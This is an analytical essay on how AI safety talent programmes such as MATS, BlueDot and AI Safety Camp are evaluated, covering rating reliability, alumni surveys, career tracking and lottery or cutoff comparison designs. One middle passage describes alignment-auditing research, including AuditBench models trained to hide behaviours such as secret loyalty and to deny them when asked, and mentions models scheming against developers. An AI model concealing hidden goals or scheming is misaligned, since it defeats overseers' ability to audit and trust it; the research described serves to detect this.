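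*Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, which covers all the cohorts together, reports that average ratings hardly changed in cohorts 6 to 9, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, with 25 to 35% of fellows getting 8 or more. These steady averages don't establish that quality stayed the same while MATS became more selective, because mentors may mark fellows against the others they have met recently. In that case, the average would stay near 7 whether fellows were improving or getting worse. The mentors also change from one cohort to the next. MATS could check whether their standards had shifted by asking each new group of mentors to rate the same few samples of anonymous past work.

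People who know the programme well disagree about whether quality has risen or fallen. In the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that mentors' ratings, placements and coding scores had all consistently risen, though he had no plots ready. The unsigned analysis contradicts him on ratings. One critic thought it obvious that the median participant had become worse, and claimed that half of the participants could barely explain why AI might threaten human existence. A fellow who attended cohorts 4 and 8 guessed that quality had slipped a little. In cohort 8 he met fewer people who greatly impressed him, but also fewer who were very incompetent.

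Part of this dispute is about which qualities matter. Kidd agreed with the critic that more and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research, usually in machine learning, and less about strategic knowledge of AI safety, but he sees this as a good thing. Fellows could therefore be improving on the qualities mentors rate while getting worse on those the critic values, and a funder who looked only at the ratings would miss the decline.

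Other measures of the same people don't agree much with mentors' ratings. MATS has fellows write a research plan, which reviewers score. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores had rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, and correlations close to zero with later publications. The reviewers may be judging something that mentors don't, such as whether a project would reduce risk, or they may be scoring more or less at random.

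Fellows need time to publish, so raw publication counts favour older cohorts. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows from cohort 6 had published since the programme, with 33 citations on average, compared with 12 of 87 from cohort 9, with an average of two. But cohort 6 had about two years to publish, while cohort 9 had about six months. A fair comparison would count what each cohort had published by the same number of months after it finished.

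### How well expert reviewers agree

If single ratings are noisy, averaging several should help, and MATS does this when it chooses mentors. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors, and MATS asked 12 advisors from safety organisations, AI companies, policy institutes and funders to score the applicants whose field they knew. The median applicant got four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research diverse.

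MATS published this procedure in some detail, but no figure for how closely the advisors agreed. No such figure seems to be public for grant proposals in AI safety either, which is a serious gap in a field that allocates so much money by expert judgement. The figure matters because it determines how many reviewers are enough. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores correlates with the average from another *k* similar reviewers at

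*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average of four reviewers' ratings has a respectable reliability of 0.8 if the correlation between any two reviewers' ratings, *r*, is 0.5. If *r* is 0.2, the reliability is only 0.5, and reaching 0.8 would take 16 reviewers.

The closest available evidence on reviewer agreement is in *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, an unsigned analysis that compares each MATS research group's ranking of its own applicants with MATS's central score. The median rank correlation is about 0.20, with some groups above 0.5 and others below zero. The correlation is an imperfect measure of agreement because groups want different people. Those working on interpretability (how models work inside) give a lot of weight to mathematics, while those working on AI control prefer software engineering and soft skills. Range restriction probably lowers the correlation too. Still,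 an applicant's chances appear to depend a great deal on which mentor reads the application.

Averaging ratings removes only the errors that differ between reviewers. MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. If all the advisors overrate the same kind of research, they will agree closely and still be wrong. MATS suspected some bias among its advisors and tried to correct for it when choosing among applicants with middling scores.

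Outsiders can't easily check for such bias because the advisors are anonymous. One reader said that summaries of where advisors worked meant little, and that MATS should name the advisors. Kidd explained that MATS had kept the list private so that advisors could be honest without fear of a backlash. MATS could have answered part of the objection without exposing anyone by publishing each advisor's scores without names.

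### Whether alignment research should have progress metrics

A metric that everyone accepted would make expert opinion less important. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes a metric for alignment auditing, which means examining an AI model for hidden goals or other dangerous tendencies. He complains that people in alignment don't know how to tell whether their work is succeeding, whereas people who design model architectures know exactly which number they are trying to improve.

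His proposal works like this:

1. Researchers train models to have a known flaw, and build a standard set of them.
2. An AI agent investigates each model, using whatever auditing tools researchers have given it.
3. The score is how often the agent finds the flaw.
4. A new tool counts as progress if it raises the score.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, have since built a set of this kind in *AuditBench* (2026). It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models were trained not to disclose these behaviours when asked directly.

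An agreed metric would appeal to field-builders because newcomers would know what to work on and funders could see which approaches were working. Marks lists the difficulty of growing the field among the drawbacks of not having one.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. In his view, the best science introduces new concepts, which nobody can score on the same scale as the old ones. He thinks alignment is a problem in the first place because machine learning researchers pursue better numbers instead of explaining how artificial minds work. He considers bad metrics worse than none, and thinks it's healthy for junior researchers to be unsure what to do, because the subject is confusing. He also sees it as a good sign that the field is hard to grow, since outsiders struggle to follow a subject that is changing fast.

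Marks replied that he also thinks bad metrics are worse than none, and that he was defending this particular metric rather than metrics in general. He argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb. He added that Ngo's argument counts against setting researchers any concrete problem in advance, with or without a numerical metric. Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Another commenter sided with Marks, arguing that the goal is to engineer safe systems and that understanding them is only a means to it.

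Marks seems right that the argument has to be about this metric, not metrics in general. The most specific objection came from a commenter who would not trust a model that passed such an audit, even if the auditors had found every planted flaw. A planted flaw may differ from one that arises in training, and a capable system might exploit whatever the auditors overlook. As with other surrogates, the audit relies on an assumption of comparability, here between planted and natural flaws. Researchers can partly test this assumption. When someone discovers a natural flaw by other means, they can check whether the tools that scored best on planted flaws would have found it. That test wouldn't cover a system much more capable than any they had examined.

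Benchmarks already guide research, including research done by AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to improve a model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. The best methods significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception, and largely preserved the model's general abilities. If AI can do more of the work that has a metric, human researchers will be most useful for work without one, where funders find quality hardest to measure. Optimising heavily for benchmarks also makes Goodhart's law a more pressing worry.

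### Whether the field selects for easy problems

John Wentworth, who mentored some of MATS's early fellows, argues more broadly that the field selects for problems that are tractable rather than important. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Someone who attacks the hardest part of alignment usually has nothing to show for it after a year, while someone who picks an easier problem gets results that bring funding, status and students, and those students learn to pick similar problems.

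A field can drift toward easy problems quickly even if everyone is sincere. Suppose 50 researchers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and in a year 10% of the first group and 60% of the second get a visible result. If funders renew only the people with results, 5 of the 35 who remain will be working on hard problems. Citations per researcher will have gone up, and mentors' ratings probably will have too.

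A commenter on Kidd's post made the same charge against MATS. He wrote that it had replaced nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment with people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors in particular. He thought both did important research, and said MATS had dropped them after consulting experts in their field and past fellows. The critic admitted that his comment was low-effort and called MATS the best-run organisation he had come across. But he didn't think deferring to a committee excused anyone from judging which research matters, and he mainly disagreed with what most of the field believes.

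MATS's figures show its committees changing the mix of topics. In its winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS planned to make its research less dominated by interpretability. A year later, its advisors accepted relatively few interpretability researchers as mentors and relatively many who worked on evaluations, oversight and control. Readers could see this change as a sensible correction or as a shift towards whatever is easiest to study, depending on what they already think of the topics.

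Another commenter on Kidd's post gave the best reply to Wentworth's worry, arguing that the easier work is itself useful. Training models to behave well, auditing them and monitoring them in use all reduce the risk, on this view, especially if AI improves gradually. Developers would then have more chances to catch early signs of a model scheming against them, and more time to use mostly trustworthy models for safety research. But if dangerous systems arrive without milder failures to learn from, methods tuned on today's models may be of little help, however well the researchers and their papers score.

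## Surveys and career tracking of participants

To find out whether a programme changed participants' careers, an evaluator can ask them or look up where they work now. Most of the results field-builders publish come from one of these two methods.

### Coefficient Giving's two surveys

Coefficient Giving has twice asked people who work on global catastrophic risks, or seem likely to, what shaped their careers. It ran the first survey in autumn 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. According to its account of the methods, it had advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommend people with especially promising careers. It invited 242 people, offered each $200 and got 217 replies. The form probably took about three hours to complete.

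Respondents first described how they had come to their work. They then listed anything since their early teens that had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important items. Open Philanthropy asked them to look beyond effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible that includes many people in AI safety. Some named medical school or a supportive family. By Open Philanthropy's count, 45 to 50% of the 867 items had a clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring communities.

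After answering without prompts, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, authors and groups and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. The list changed the rankings a good deal. Local and student groups came first or tied for first without prompts, but fourth or seventh with the list. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second. About a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents contradicted themselves by naming something among their top four and later ranking a different item from the list higher.

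Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes say whether they like it instead. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten, so he isn't sure whether answers are more accurate with a list or without one.

The 2023 survey was similar and had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies, policy organisations and field-building organisations. Bergal reports that 60% of them named, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding among their top four influences. These are some of the individual results:

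| Influence named in the top four | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

MATS was new in 2023, and people need time to go through a programme, find work and become known to whoever draws up the invitations, so a funder who used this table to rank programmes that year would have ranked it low. The delay was also long in 2020, when most of the influences that respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018 (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*).

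The 2020 results changed what Open Philanthropy believed. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts had over 100 times as much influence as the rest, but when they converted the ratings into points, the top items on their list got only about 40 times as many as the bottom ones. Among student and local groups, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the reported benefit.

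### Why the surveys give no effect size

Bergal uses the surveys to answer a sceptic who thinks careers are too chaotic for anyone to influence deliberately. The surveys support her on this, because nearly 200 people who could have named anything in their lives named something her team was funding, and it would be strange if all of them were mistaken.

But a funder can't learn from the surveys how much a programme raises someone's chance of entering the field, which is *p* in the multiplier argument. Nearly everyone who answered was already in the field or close to it. If the 82 people who credited a university group came from groups with 1,000 members in total, about 8% of members entered the field and credited their group. If the groups had 50,000 members, the share would be under 0.2%, but the survey results would be the same. Even the 8% would not be the groups' effect, because some of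 the 82 would have entered without a group.

Rose makes the same point when he calls his results "primarily data about success stories". The survey missed people whom a group had put off entirely. If a retreat recruits five students and convinces 20 others that AI safety is a cult, only the five can appear in a survey like this one.

Open Philanthropy's selection of respondents also favoured people its grantees had reached. It looked for people who knew effective altruist ideas well, or who had close enough ties to the community that such personal questions wouldn't seem odd. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations on the list of 34. A researcher who took up AI safety during a doctorate and never met an effective altruist was unlikely to be invited.

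If Coefficient Giving chose respondents in much the same way in 2023, the 60% applies to the part of the field nearest to its own grants. That would explain why most respondents credited a funded programme even though most of the growth in safety papers at major conferences came from authors with no visible link to one.

### Alumni who don't reply

Surveys of a single programme have a clearer starting group, everyone who took part. Their main weakness is that many alumni don't answer. MATS published an alumni survey in 2024 with a response rate of 46%, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026). Kidd still quotes the survey's finding that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

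If that 78% is a share of everyone who replied, the share among all alumni must lie between two limits:

- If nobody who stayed silent would have agreed: 0.46 × 78% ≈ 36%
- If all of them would have agreed: 36% + 54% = 90%

The same limits apply to any question that 78% of respondents answered yes to, including whether they work on AI safety. The distance between the limits always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 54 percentage points, and analysis of the replies can't reduce it.

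Alumni who have done well are probably more likely to reply, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above it. A programme can find out by following up a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. For MATS, answers from 30 of them would have been more informative than another hundred from enthusiastic alumni. If 15 of the 30 had agreed, its best estimate would have been 36% + 0.5 × 54%, or 63%.

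MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a chapter of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, gives no response rate and warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni.

The chapter's employment figures are hard to believe in any case, and the answers were probably miscoded. The chapter breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort, and its percentages imply that 101 of these people had worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier AI company, which would mean that at least 81 had worked at both. All 18 respondents from the newest cohort are counted as having worked at a frontier company, although they had only just finished the programme or were still in it.

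The answers about how MATS helped look more usable. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), then a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The chapter concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills. That is true if the last three answers are added together, but skills were the most common single answer. The distinction matters because better skills add to the amount of good research, while a better CV may only change which applicant gets the job.

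### Looking up careers

An evaluator can avoid most of the non-response problem by searching for participants online. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research used both a survey and online searches to evaluate AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which teams of newcomers work on a research project with a mentor. Only 24 of about 249 past participants answered the survey, and 4 of those 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 1.6% to 92%, depending on how the others would have answered.

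Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up 101 people who had attended three of the camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project. They then removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, assuming these people were more likely to have entered AI research anyway. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Holton had expected to find almost nobody, and thought the rate for future camps would most likely be 5 to 10%.

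With only 8 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4 to 15%. The larger uncertainty is which participants needed the camp to enter the field. Someone with no research experience who applies to an AI safety camp already wants to enter the field, and might have got there through another programme. But some of the 13 people whom Holton and Yagudin excluded may have needed the camp to change direction.

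BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* (2024) reports on all 342 people BlueDot offered places in 2022. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, using public profiles and an alumni survey, it found that 123 (36%) were working on it roughly full-time.

Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20, who had shown no such interest, would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion credits the course with all 20. Those 20 would be 16% of the 123, somewhat above the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed in its estimate for BlueDot's alumni.

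Giving BlueDot credit for only 20 of the 105 people is fairly cautious, but the number could be too high or too low. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, and some people with no interest in AI safety that January would have become interested without any course. Some of the other 85 might never have acted on their tentative plans without the course. BlueDot also admits that it didn't know who attended the sessions in 2022 or did the reading, so the 123 could include people who dropped out after a week.

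BlueDot Impact is much less careful in its current advertising. It claims on its website that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters complains that it doesn't define such roles or explain how it got the figure.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay gathered LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 192 from three that focus on governance and policy (GovAI, Talos and IAPS). Around 80% of alumni still seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional, because he extracted the data partly with AI tools and judged by eye whether each job counted as AI safety work. The figure may also be too high, because his method misses people who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

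Clay also estimates that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, now work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, an outcome that a safety funder might regret. A programme that reports only its successes would leave these people out.

Follow-ups from 2026 are less detailed. Talos, which prepares people for policy careers, counts 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) as successes, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in a fundraising appeal. Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs the mentoring programme SPAR, used an AI agent to search for former participants and checked the results by hand. It found about 80 people working full-time at what it considers core AI safety organisations.

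Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the 80. SPAR alone expects to accept more than 500 people in its current round. Kairos claims most of the credit for a very large fraction of the 80, partly because many of them had taken part only in its own programmes. That rules out other programmes as the cause, but without Kairos these people might still have entered the field alone or through a different programme.

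### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Evaluators who use surveys to estimate a programme's counterfactual effect usually ask participants about it directly. Open Philanthropy asked its respondents whether another event would have had a similar impact if a given one hadn't happened. MATS asked alumni whether their publication would exist without the programme. Other evaluators rate a participant's prospects before and after a programme, then multiply the change by the share the participant credits to the programme. If the rating rises from 3 to 8 and the participant credits the programme with 20% of the change, the programme gets 1 point.

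People find these questions hard for several reasons:

- They see only one version of their lives. A fellow at MATS doesn't know which other fellowship would have taken her, or whether she would have applied again a year later.
- They like a good story. Rose thinks it plausible that people overrate the importance of particular events in their lives, especially subtle ones.
- They are grateful. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a page of testimonials from a research fellowship, quotes a fellow who thinks it "highly likely" that they would otherwise not have their current job. People rarely write such things about a programme they disliked.
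- They know who is asking. Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer in 2020, and many people in the field depend on its grants.

Participants' gratitude is a problem for surveys outside AI safety too. *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026) criticises investors and charities in poor countries for relying on surveys in which people rate their own experience of a programme, though it accepts that such surveys are cheap and give beneficiaries a voice.

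The wording of the answers also matters. MATS's 78% combines "possibly" and "probably". Suppose that of 100 alumni, 50 answered "possibly", meaning a 30% chance that their paper would not exist without MATS, and 28 answered "probably", meaning a 70% chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 35 papers (50 × 0.3 + 28 × 0.7), less than half of the 78 that a reader might credit to it. Asking alumni for a percentage would remove the need to interpret these words, though the percentages would still be guesses.

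Participants can more easily give honest answers about their behaviour than about how their lives might otherwise have gone. Thomas-Walters thinks the most important result in MATS's 2024 report may be that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated would probably have found another way into the field. Kidd replies that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster. But in the figures he quotes, only 24% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by at least a month.

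Participants also can't report what happened to other people. An alumna who gets a research job may know that she wouldn't have applied without the fellowship, but only the employer knows who else was on the shortlist. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that even partly addresses this: 80,000 Hours, which notes that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

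### Dividing the credit for one career

Adam Kaufman's career can appear on three lists of successes, and Clay's data show similar overlap among fellowships alone. Of the 647 alumni, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so if every fellowship counts everyone it taught, the fellowships' totals add up to at least 786. Including courses, retreats and student groups would raise that number further.

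Asking each programme for its counterfactual effect doesn't prevent double counting, because two programmes can each truthfully claim the same career if the person needed both. The total can also be too low. Suppose a student attended a reading group and a fellowship, and either would have been enough to bring her into the field. Neither made a difference given the other, so she adds nothing to the total, even though she wouldn't have entered the field without at least one of them.

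Open Philanthropy dealt with this in 2020 by splitting credit. When a respondent named 80,000 Hours' coaching, for example, it usually gave half a point to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach. This makes the totals add up, which is useful for a rough comparison of programmes, but a programme's share of the credit doesn't predict what would be lost if it closed. If the student needs both the reading group and the fellowship, closing either one loses the whole career, but if the two are interchangeable, closing one loses nothing. A funder deciding whether to renew one grant should ask what would happen if only that programme closed. To judge whether a whole portfolio was worthwhile, the funder should count each person once, as Bergal did for the 60% figure.

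### Who does the evaluating

BlueDot, MATS and Kairos tracked their own alumni, and Coefficient Giving surveyed the field about programmes it had funded. AI Safety Camp used an outside evaluator, Arb, but the camp commissioned the work itself, two of Arb's directors were camp alumni, and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft.

Thomas-Walters reviewed material published by 17 programmes, including the Horizon and Talos policy fellowships. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. None of them had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and two put caveats next to their main figure. After she published her review, the training programme ML4Good released an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment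 includes a response rate and an attempt to adjust for people who didn't reply.

Unpublished evaluations may be better. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times, and he expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. So the "shallow retrospective" that Kairos announced together with a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving may not have been the main reason for the grant.

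Kidd also doubts that an outside evaluator would necessarily do better than Coefficient Giving, which employs many of the people who understand the research. This is a fair point about judging whether a fellow's work reduces risk, which even experts disagree about, but a weak one about checking whether someone has a job in AI safety. That check takes a clear definition and some patience, and an outsider has less reason to count borderline cases generously. Publishing the internal investigations would also help, since other people could then look for mistakes.

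### How much the answers are worth

The best reason to trust these self-reports is that well-informed people keep giving similar answers. Respondents often named university groups and 80,000 Hours without prompting in both 2020 and 2023. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* also found that people often credited 80,000 Hours, local groups and personal contact with other effective altruists. That survey was open to the whole movement and had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's. Rose says he treats his results as one input alongside a grantmaker's other evidence.

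Agreement of this kind makes it unlikely that the rankings are just noise. But respondents could still share the same errors, because people from one movement who have read the same books may well tell similar stories about themselves. The answers are therefore more useful for comparing programmes of the same kind and age than for estimating how many people any of them led into the field.

Survey answers can still be informative about individuals. Suppose a fellowship has 100 alumni in the field and caused 20 of those careers. If 80% of those 20 alumni credit the fellowship with their careers, and 20% of the other 80 mistakenly do the same, then 16 people in each group will credit it. So if an alumna credits the fellowship, a funder's confidence that it caused her career should rise from 20% to 50%. But counting everyone who credits it would give 32 careers instead of 20.

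If the funder knew the two error rates, she could correct the total: (32% − 20%) ÷ (80% − 20%) = 20%. To learn them, she would need to find out how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, which requires looking at people who never took part.

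## Experiments and comparison groups

The applicants a fellowship turned down are the people most like its alumni. MATS, for example, made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection process. But an evaluator can't directly compare fellows with everyone else who applied, because selectors with any skill choose people who would have done better anyway.

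The three main ways to get a comparison group are to choose among some of the applicants by lottery, to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, and to compare fellows with rejected applicants who had similar records. None of the 17 AI safety programmes that Thomas-Walters reviewed had published such a comparison, but researchers have used these methods to evaluate programmes for economists, doctors and judges.

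### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

A lottery doesn't have to cover everyone. A fellowship with 100 places could run one like this:

1. Offer 70 places to the strongest applicants, and reject those who are clearly unsuitable.
2. Take the next 60 people, whom the selectors can hardly tell apart, and draw lots for the other 30 places.
3. Look up all 60 people after one, three and five years.
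4. Compare the share of the lucky 30 who work in the field with the share of the unlucky 30.

Since only chance separates the two groups, any large difference between their later careers probably comes from the fellowship. The result applies to borderline applicants and is weak evidence about the 70 who got in automatically. It is useful to a funder considering whether to pay for more places, because those places would go to people near the borderline.

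The organisers of CeMENT, a two-day mentoring workshop for women economists in junior academic posts, chose participants by lottery from all suitable applicants. Participants met in groups of four or five with one or two senior women, spent about an hour on each participant's work, and heard panels on publishing, grants and tenure. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 applicants from six rounds between 2004 and 2014. By autumn 2018, 4 to 14 years had passed since each woman's lottery.

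| Outcome in 2018 | Share of all 365 women | Effect of the workshop, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has tenure or a job that can lead to it | 74% | +11 | 0 to 22 |
| Has tenure anywhere | 55% | −5 | −17 to 6 |
| Has tenure at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 | 1 to 17 |
| Has tenure at an institution outside the top 200 | 19% | −12 | −22 to −2 |
| Works outside academia | 23% | −10 | −20 to 1 |

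The workshop seems to have kept women in academia and moved some of them to better departments, without raising the number with tenure. An evaluator who had recorded only tenure would have concluded that the workshop did nothing. Evaluators could make the same mistake with an AI safety fellowship that changes where people work more than whether they work in the field.

These results are uncertain even though the experiment was randomised. The intervals are wide, the main table tests nine outcomes, and the researchers registered the experiment only after it had begun, so one or two of the effects could be due to chance. The estimated effects were also larger in the first round. Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* that women in that round had three extra publications and 0.4 extra grants after five years. Across all six rounds, the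 estimates were 1.6 extra publications and 0.15 extra grants before tenure. The measures differ somewhat, but a funder who had extrapolated from the first round would probably have expected too much.

CeMENT also provides a rough test of whether publications are a good surrogate for tenure. If the workshop affected top-50 tenure only by increasing publications and grants, it should show no effect among women with equal numbers of both. Adjusting for publications and grants reduced the estimated effect by only a third, from 9.3 percentage points to 6.2, which suggests that contacts or advice also mattered. But the adjusted estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the remaining effect could be zero.

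Two of the study's methods would be easy to copy. Ginther and colleagues traced careers through CVs, university websites and LinkedIn, and failed to find only seven women. They also corrected for the 28 of 163 lottery losers who reapplied and got into a later workshop. The correction in effect divides the gap in outcomes between winners and losers by the gap in attendance. Because 100% of winners and 17% of losers attended, a gap of about 9 percentage points in jobs becomes an effect of about 11 points.

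CeMENT's participants already had academic jobs, so the trial is better evidence for workshops that help researchers stay and advance than for courses that recruit beginners. Still, it shows that the effect of a two-day event can be detectable years later.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who score 69 and 71 should be nearly identical, except that only those with 71 get a place. An evaluator can plot later careers against scores, fit a line on each side of 70 and measure the gap between the lines at 70. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires that nothing else changes at 70 and that nobody raises a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 71.

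A cutoff can be used to estimate the effect of a place even if it doesn't fully determine who gets one. Suppose that crossing it raises the chance of a place from 10% to 60%, and raises the share of people who later work in the field by 5 percentage points. The effect of a place is then 5 ÷ 0.5, or 10 percentage points.

In summer 2026, MATS advanced only the top 600 or so applicants by overall score to the mentors' research groups, which almost never chose anyone near the bottom of the 600. If crossing that cutoff raised a person's chance of a place from 0 to 2%, even a fellowship that raised the chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points would make applicants just above the cutoff only 0.4 points more likely to have one than those just below. Detecting that difference would take about 245,000 applicants on each side.

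A better comparison is between the last person on each group's ranked list to get an offer and the first person not to, since the two may be very similar. Each group has only a few people this close to the cutoff, so MATS would have to combine many groups and several rounds. It would also have to fix the number of places in advance. Otherwise, a mentor who badly wants the next person on her list could ask for one more place, which would move the cutoff to suit an unusual applicant.

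A cutoff design requires little change from selectors, but it generally needs several times as many people as a lottery for the same precision, because the evaluator has to estimate how careers vary with scores as well as the jump at the cutoff.

### Comparing applicants with similar records

When there is neither a lottery nor a usable cutoff, an evaluator can still compare like with like. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weaker applicants seek 100 places, and a fellowship raises everyone's chance of a safety career by 10 points:

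| Applicants | Admitted | Share with a safety career if admitted | Share if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 of 100 | 80% | 70% |
| Weaker | 20 of 100 | 30% | 20% |

Overall, 70% of admitted applicants and 30% of rejected applicants end up in safety careers, a gap of 40 percentage points. Comparing strong applicants with each other, and weaker applicants with each other, gives the correct effect of 10 points. When there are many characteristics to match on, evaluators often weight people instead. An admitted person whose record gave them a 20% chance of admission counts five times, and one with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. Evaluators weight rejected people the same way, using their chance of rejection. The two groups then have similar records on average.

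*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) applies this method to a programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that trained young doctors in research for two or three years. During the Vietnam War, doctors could serve there instead of in the armed forces, so the programme attracted many applicants who would otherwise have had little interest in research. The study covers 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 took part in the programme. It follows all but 13 of them until 2017, retirement or death.

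After training, 69% of participants went into a research job, compared with 46% of the others. In Azoulay and colleagues' regressions, the difference was 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the adjustment. Participants also published about 93% more over their careers before weighting and 68% more after. Across the measures of research output, adjustment shrank the estimated effect by a factor of 1.5 to 3, even though every man in the comparison had passed the same first screening. A funder who compares fellows with rejected finalists without adjusting for their records should expect an error at least that large.

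Weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers noticed but nobody recorded. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers noticed much, since few applicants had done any research and studies find that unstructured interviews add little to a CV. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got in largely because his interviewer liked his background in literature. The estimated effect on publications was also at least as large among the 59% of applicants who had published nothing, whose research ability the interviewers had little evidence to judge. But if the interviewers could recognise ambition, the programme would look more effective than it was, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that this may explain some of their results.

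The researchers tried to use the draft lottery, which randomly decided who was liable for military service, to estimate the programme's effect. The lottery could have helped if men whose numbers made them liable had been more likely to enter the programme. They weren't, so it couldn't be used to estimate the effect.

This study has the strongest evidence of the three on persistence. The share of participants working in research fell from 69% in their first job to 52% in their last, decades later, but the gap between participants and others did not seem to narrow. Azoulay and colleagues later reported in an abstract that participants also trained more people who became successful researchers, which is the kind of second-generation effect that advocates of field-building hope for.

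A 12-week fellowship probably could not match much of this. The NIH trained its participants for at least two years, attracted many of the country's best young doctors because of the draft, and produced graduates when American medical schools were expanding. Azoulay and colleagues note that attempts to copy the programme elsewhere have not been very successful. The study's comparison is easier to apply to a fellowship like MATS, whose rejected applicants also have other options. Many of the doctors the NIH rejected got research training elsewhere, and participants spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the study measures what the NIH added to the next best option.

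The study was possible only because in 2015 an archivist found the rejected applicants' index cards, which historians had assumed were destroyed. AI safety programmes could make future studies much easier by keeping applicants' names and scores and getting permission to look the applicants up later.

### Comparing people who took a course at different times

If nearly everyone suitable eventually takes a course, those who take it later can serve as a comparison group for those who take it sooner. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) used this approach in *Ideas Have Consequences* to study a two-week economics course that trained almost half of US federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Its funders included conservative foundations, but it attracted judges appointed by presidents of both parties. Places were first come, first served, and for about a decade applicants outnumbered places, so whether a judge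 went in one year or the next was partly luck.

Ash and colleagues compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with changes among judges on the same court who took it in other years. They left out judges who never took it, because those judges' decisions were already following a different trend. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court faced similar cases.

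After the course, appeal judges became 16 to 17 points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. In several versions of the agency analysis, votes were already shifting before the judges attended, and Ash and colleagues can't fully rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing.

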